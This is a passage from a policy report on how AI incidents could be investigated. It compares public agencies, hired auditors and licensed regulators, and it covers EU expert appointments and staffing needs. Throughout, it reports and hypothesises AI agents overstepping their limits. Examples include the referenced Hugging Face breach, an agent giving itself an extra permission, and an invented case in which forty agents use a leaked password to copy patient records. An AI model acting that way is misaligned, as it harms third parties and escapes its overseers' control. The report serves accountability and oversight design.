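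The case for separating investigators from promoters and regulators is strong, and Congress accepted it in 1974 when it cut the NTSB's last ties to the Department of Transportation. The American testing centre now has "Advancing Innovation" in its name, so it would be awkward for it to report that a leading developer had been reckless. The ROOT CAUSE board could not regulate, and Infosecurity Magazine says the bill provides for regular oversight by Congress, but CISA would still host the board. Greene suggests moving the CSRB's staff to the Office of the National Cyber Director. That would take them out of CISA but put them in a White House office whose director Trump has just removed.

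Outside review is the cheapest safeguard and the best suited to keeping investigators competent. Every year, a few specialists from universities and other countries' institutes could re-examine one finished case with full access to its evidence, then publish their criticisms. They would notice if the agency had accepted a developer's explanation too easily or used methods that no longer worked. They could not review cases the agency never opened, so the agency should also publish its reasons for declining to investigate any incident that met its criteria.

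### Political dependence and industry pay

Commercial and political dependence distort investigations in different ways. A private investigator who needs clients has a reason to be a little lenient in every case, and outsiders may never notice. Political pressure on government investigators comes and goes with governments, can make them too harsh as well as too lenient, and is often public, as it was when the CSRB lost all its members at once. The damage is still not easy to repair. Nobody has refilled the CSRB after nearly two years, while a government could assign a different private firm to the next case within weeks.

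The evidence on client-paid auditors is also stronger than the evidence on political pressure. In Gujarat, researchers measured how much client-paid auditors distorted their results and how much a new system improved them. No comparable experiment exists for political pressure, so the case against public investigators rests on a few case histories, most of them recent and American. This difference in evidence does not show that client payment is the greater danger.

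Suppose, as a rough illustration, that a public agency exposes 90% of serious mistakes when it is working and none when it has no members or money, while a private firm chosen by the developer exposes 60% all the time. The agency exposes more mistakes overall if it is out of action for less than a third of the time. If the private firm exposes only 30%, like the lenient auditor in the earlier example, the agency could be out of action for up to two-thirds of the time. The CSRB started work in February 2022 and has had no members for about 23 of the 58 months since, or 40%. The NTSB has had much shorter interruptions, such as the government shutdowns of 2013 and 2018–19, when it furloughed most of its staff and suspended most of its investigations.

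The percentages for exposed mistakes are invented, and they ignore when each kind of investigator is most likely to fail. A government is most likely to disable an agency when a case embarrasses the government, and a private firm is most likely to be lenient when the truth would hurt its client most. In both cases, the average would overstate how well investigators perform in the cases that matter. Hiring private firms with public money doesn't avoid either problem, because the firm then depends on officials for its next contract and may still want work from developers.

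People outside government could check for political influence in ways that private contracts don't allow. They could compare how often the agency opened cases against companies in and out of political favour, adjusting for how many reported incidents met its criteria. They could also track how long finished reports waited for publication and how many senior investigators resigned during a case. With five developers and a handful of incidents a year, it would take several years of data to show a reliable pattern, but a finished report that stayed unpublished for six months would be worth asking about immediately.

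## How agency staff and outside experts could share the work

Supporters of a public agency rarely expect it to do all the technical work itself. According to Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena would let their agency work with outsiders such as METR. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that government needs its own technical experts. Both sides could therefore accept a design in which officials hold the legal powers, a small public staff understands the technology, and outside specialists do much of the analysis. They still disagree about who should decide what to investigate, how far to look, and when the evidence is good enough to publish.

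*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, proposes making the federal testing centre the government's lead on AI risks. Government, companies and nonprofits would rehearse incidents together, and a permanent process would be set up to review incidents afterwards. Information sharing would be voluntary, but officials would prepare a plan to make it compulsory in case that proved inadequate. Arnold and Llerena want compulsory powers from the start. In a regulatory market, the licensed private regulator would lead and government would check its results.

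Who leads the investigation matters less for small incidents. If an agent gives itself an extra permission and harms nobody, the developer's private auditor or regulator can investigate, provided it reports its findings and a public body can take over. If an agent breaks into another company's systems, a public body should lead, because it can insist on examining subjects that the developer might leave out of a contract, such as how the developer's staff responded to early warnings.

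### Which tasks need public authority

| Task | Who should do it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering a developer to preserve and hand over evidence | Officials | A developer can refuse a contractor |
| Opening and closing a case | Officials | The decision can protect or damage a company |
| Publishing findings and ruling on redactions | Officials | Somebody has to answer to the public for what stays secret |
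| Reading logs | Mostly contractors | The amount of work varies greatly from month to month |
| Rerunning models and analysing training data | Mostly contractors | The skills are rare and go out of date quickly |
| Specifying and checking contractors' work | Permanent staff | A contractor should not judge its own results |
| Keeping records of past cases and following up recommendations | Permanent staff | This work continues between incidents |

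Anyone can publish findings based on public evidence, as Transluce does. Investigators need government authority when the evidence contains trade secrets or the developer objects to a conclusion.

Agency officials and outside specialists should conduct interviews together. An official may be needed to make an engineer answer, and a specialist is more likely to notice if the answer makes no technical sense.

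Somebody also has to decide when a developer may restart a system after a failure. OpenAI made that decision itself before the Hugging Face attack. Perez surveyed forty laws and other AI governance instruments and found only seven with binding requirements for stopping a system. None of them fully specified what evidence a developer must preserve or when it may resume. An agency modelled on the NTSB could only advise on restarting, so another authority would have to issue any binding order.

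### Why government needs experts to judge contractors

Suppose an agency hires a firm to find out whether a model would repeat a break-in. The firm reruns the model 20 times, sees no break-in and reports that the behaviour does not recur. An official without technical training might accept this, but a specialist would know that a model that breaks in 13% of the time has about a 6% chance of producing 20 runs without a break-in. If 1,200 agents ran on that model, the number that used the message board at OpenAI, about 156 would break in. The specialist would ask for several hundred more runs and ask whether the firm had reproduced the original conditions.

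The same official would have had trouble writing the contract, because a firm told to "review the transcripts" could easily comply by reviewing the wrong ones. A better contract would require the firm to repeat METR's sampling test and report how many of the agents' actions it could not match to its records. Agency staff should then repeat part of the work themselves, including some of the reruns.

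According to LawAI, agencies often cannot recognise a good applicant. Such an agency will also find it hard to recognise a good contractor, so it should hire its first few experts before it signs large contracts.

Agencies with their own experts still need contractors. Britain's AISI has more specialists than its American counterpart, yet a notice from AISI (2025) describes a £2.3 million contract to run a fund for outside evaluations, meant to "massively increase" the number it could use. DSIT, AISI's parent department, has considered a £19.5 million agreement for evaluations, testing and research. These contracts show a public body using its own experts to buy more expertise, though they are for tests of models rather than investigations.

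### The European Commission's appointed experts

European law already lets outsiders work with public powers. The current text of the AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 92* page, allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf.

The detailed rules, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can ask for a model's weights, its source code, access to the computers that host it, the means to inspect and change its state while it runs, and everything the developer's own employees can use. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would show what the evaluators were doing. An investigator who wanted to restart a model partway through a transcript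 and change its input would need much of this access.

The European Commission can keep a standing list of experts and appoint people from it without a new selection procedure. It can also choose experts directly from the scientific panel that advises the AI Office. The panel was appointed on 1 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The Commission lists 60 members, who serve for two years. On 9 October, it held a special meeting of the panel to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of their models.

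One of the members is Hjalmar Wijk, who investigated the Hugging Face breach for METR. He would be an obvious choice for a similar case, but the Commission has to consider an expert's contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months, and METR has signed agreements with both OpenAI and Anthropic. The rule does not automatically exclude him, and METR takes no payment from developers, but the Commission might still hesitate to appoint him to examine either company. Applying the rule strictly could exclude many of the people with the most relevant experience.

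The panel itself would be slow to respond to an incident. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), a formal alert to the AI Office needs the support of at least 31 of the panel's 60 members. To request information from a developer, the member leading the task needs the support of a third of the panel. The AI Office then decides whether the request is necessary, and the Commission sends it. The Commission can assign three members to a task, one to lead and two to contribute, and pays them only for tasks the AI Office has requested. Appointing experts directly under Article 92 looks much more useful for an investigation.

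The AI Office also buys technical help. In May 2025 it sought bids for contracts worth €9 million in total, according to MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025). A copy of the tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, describes six contracts to support the office's enforcement work, including one on loss of control. A consortium led by FAR.AI won another, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and will assess frontier models as well as design tests (*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*). One member, SecureBio, had already won a similar contract from the American testing centre (SecureBio, 2026). Governments that plan to call on outside experts in an emergency may therefore be counting on the same people.

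The AI Office has about 125 staff, according to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* in The New Indian Express. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, thinks this is far too few and wants more technical staff.

Nobody yet knows how well the arrangement works after an incident. On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred and which had happened in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). It was still asking for information, a step that comes before sending in experts. The new rules concern access to models, so they also do little to help experts examine staff decisions.

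### Experts on standby in the United States

An American agency could prepare a surge team without waiting for Congress to create a reserve corps. LawAI explains that most agencies can appoint experts to work from time to time, with no end date. An agency could complete the paperwork and any security clearances in advance, then call the experts when needed. A different rule lets university staff serve for up to 130 working days a year, enough for four six-week investigations.

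These experts can lead the project they were hired for, but they cannot supervise federal employees or make final policy decisions. Those limits suit an investigation, since an outside expert could run the experiments on a model while an agency employee remained in charge of the case.

Experts can also work for the agency unpaid while their usual employer keeps paying their salary. This would save the agency money, but the agency should decline such help if the employer works for the developer under investigation or hopes to.

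The joint exercises that Egan and colleagues recommend would be a good test of these arrangements. The exercises should use real equipment and old logs, because a discussion around a table would not show whether a contractor's software can open the developer's files.

### One incident under three designs

The following incident is invented. A developer tests an unreleased model by giving data-analysis tasks to 4,000 agents. On day 1, forty of the agents find a leaked password, use it to enter the systems of a company that books hospital appointments, and copy 30,000 patient records. The developer's monitoring software raises an alert, but the engineer on call mistakes it for a fault in the test and closes it. The booking company notices the intrusion on day 3 but cannot tell who was responsible. The developer connects the alert to the intrusion on day 10. It normally deletes transcripts after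 30 days.

We assume that the agency has subpoena power and receives incident reports, that the developer hires the auditor only after the incident, and that the licensed regulator was already monitoring the developer.

| | Public agency | Hired auditor | Licensed regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who first learns that AI agents did it? | The developer, unless the agency's own search finds the source sooner | The developer | The regulator, if it notices the activity; otherwise the developer |
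| Who can demand the logs? | The agency, by law | The auditor, as far as its contract allows | The regulator, under its licence and contract |
| Who does the technical work? | Agency staff and contractors | The auditor | The regulator's staff |
| Who pays? | Taxpayers, or all developers through a levy | The developer, or the auditor's donors | The developer, through its regular fee |
| What does the public see? | A report, with the agency deciding on redactions | What the developer agreed to release | What the licence requires, possibly nothing |

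The agency's best chance to start early is on day 3, if the booking company reports the break-in to it. The agency could then order every large developer to preserve its transcripts and search them for matching activity. If the company called only the police, the agency might hear nothing until the developer reported the incident on day 10 or later. The European Commission has had this difficulty. According to ECO, Henna Virkkunen, its technology commissioner, said companies had reported incidents but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

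An insider could also come forward through the AI Office's anonymous channel for engineers, contractors and others with inside knowledge, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). The booking company would find it harder to complain, because the office's public complaints form does not cover the duties of providers of general-purpose models, and the separate channel for complaints about those duties is for businesses that build products on the models. An investigation agency should have one simple form for victims, who often won't know whether the intruder was a person or an AI agent.

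When the developer hires the auditor, the developer decides whether an investigation starts. If it called an auditor on day 10 and the two took nine days to agree terms, the auditor would arrive on day 19, eleven days before the first transcripts were due for deletion. A contract signed in advance could get the auditor there on day 11 and stop the deletion at once. Even then, the auditor could get the booking company's records only if the company agreed. If the contract covered only the model's behaviour, the auditor might also be unable to question the engineer who closed the alert.

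The licensed regulator could find the problem first. If it read 80 of the 4,000 transcripts, chosen at random, it would have about a 55% chance of seeing at least one from the forty agents. It would also know the developer's systems and could start work immediately. But if it had approved the test environment, government would have to investigate the regulator too.

An investigation could combine all three. The agency would order that the evidence be preserved and decide the scope. An outside team cleared in advance would rerun the model, and the developer's regulator would hand over its records and answer questions as a witness. The agency's staff would check the reruns and write the conclusions. Organising this would still take some time, because each outside team would need access to the evidence and a clear assignment. The investigation also could not start unless someone told the agency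 about the failure.

### How many investigators to employ

The number of permanent staff the agency needs depends mainly on how many cases there are and how deeply it investigates them, and neither is known. This illustration treats METR's 44 known incidents as one year's total, which they are not, and assumes that 11 merit investigation. The three investigators at OpenAI spent six days there, or 18 person-days. At that rate, 11 investigations would take 198 person-days, slightly less than the 220 or so days one employee works in a year.

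One post would be far too few. The figure of 18 person-days excludes some of the writing, and the investigators didn't have time to absorb all their analysis. If each case took ten times as much work, it would need 180 person-days, or six people for six weeks. That is more consistent with METR's view that a full investigation takes weeks or months.

| Assumption | Calculation | Full-time posts |
|---|---|---|
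| 11 cases at 18 person-days each | 198 ÷ 220 | 0.9 |
| 11 cases at 180 person-days each | 1,980 ÷ 220 | 9 |
| Investigators also spend a quarter of their time on research and training | 9 ÷ 0.75 | 12 |
| Management and support | 12 + 5 | 17 |

The five additional posts are a head of investigations, a lawyer, a contracts manager and two engineers to run secure computers. A staff of seventeen would be nearly as large as that of the whole American testing centre in late 2025.

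Overlapping cases are the main reason to add outside experts to the agency's staff. With six people on each case for six weeks, an average of 1.5 cases would be open at once. If cases arrived at random, two or more would be open about 44% of the time, and nine investigators could not fully staff two. Twelve could if they postponed their research, and there would then be enough staff for every open case about 81% of the time. Adding six outside experts would raise this to 93%, and adding twelve would raise it to 98%. The real figures would probably be worse, because incidents with a shared cause, such as a faulty test that several developers use, tend to come to light together.

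The agency would need more than twelve names on its list to be sure of getting twelve people. If half were likely to be busy or have a conflict of interest, it would need 24.

The estimate depends heavily on the number of cases. The investigations alone would require 3.3 posts for four cases a year and 36 for all 44. But an agency with four cases a year should still employ more than three or four investigators, because an inquiry like the one into the Hugging Face breach needs at least four kinds of expertise. Employing two people in each field, or eight in total, would ensure that one resignation did not leave the agency without a skill. At that caseload, eight investigators could cover the open cases without outside help about 90% of the time. An agency could therefore start with eight and decide after a year of real cases whether to hire four more.
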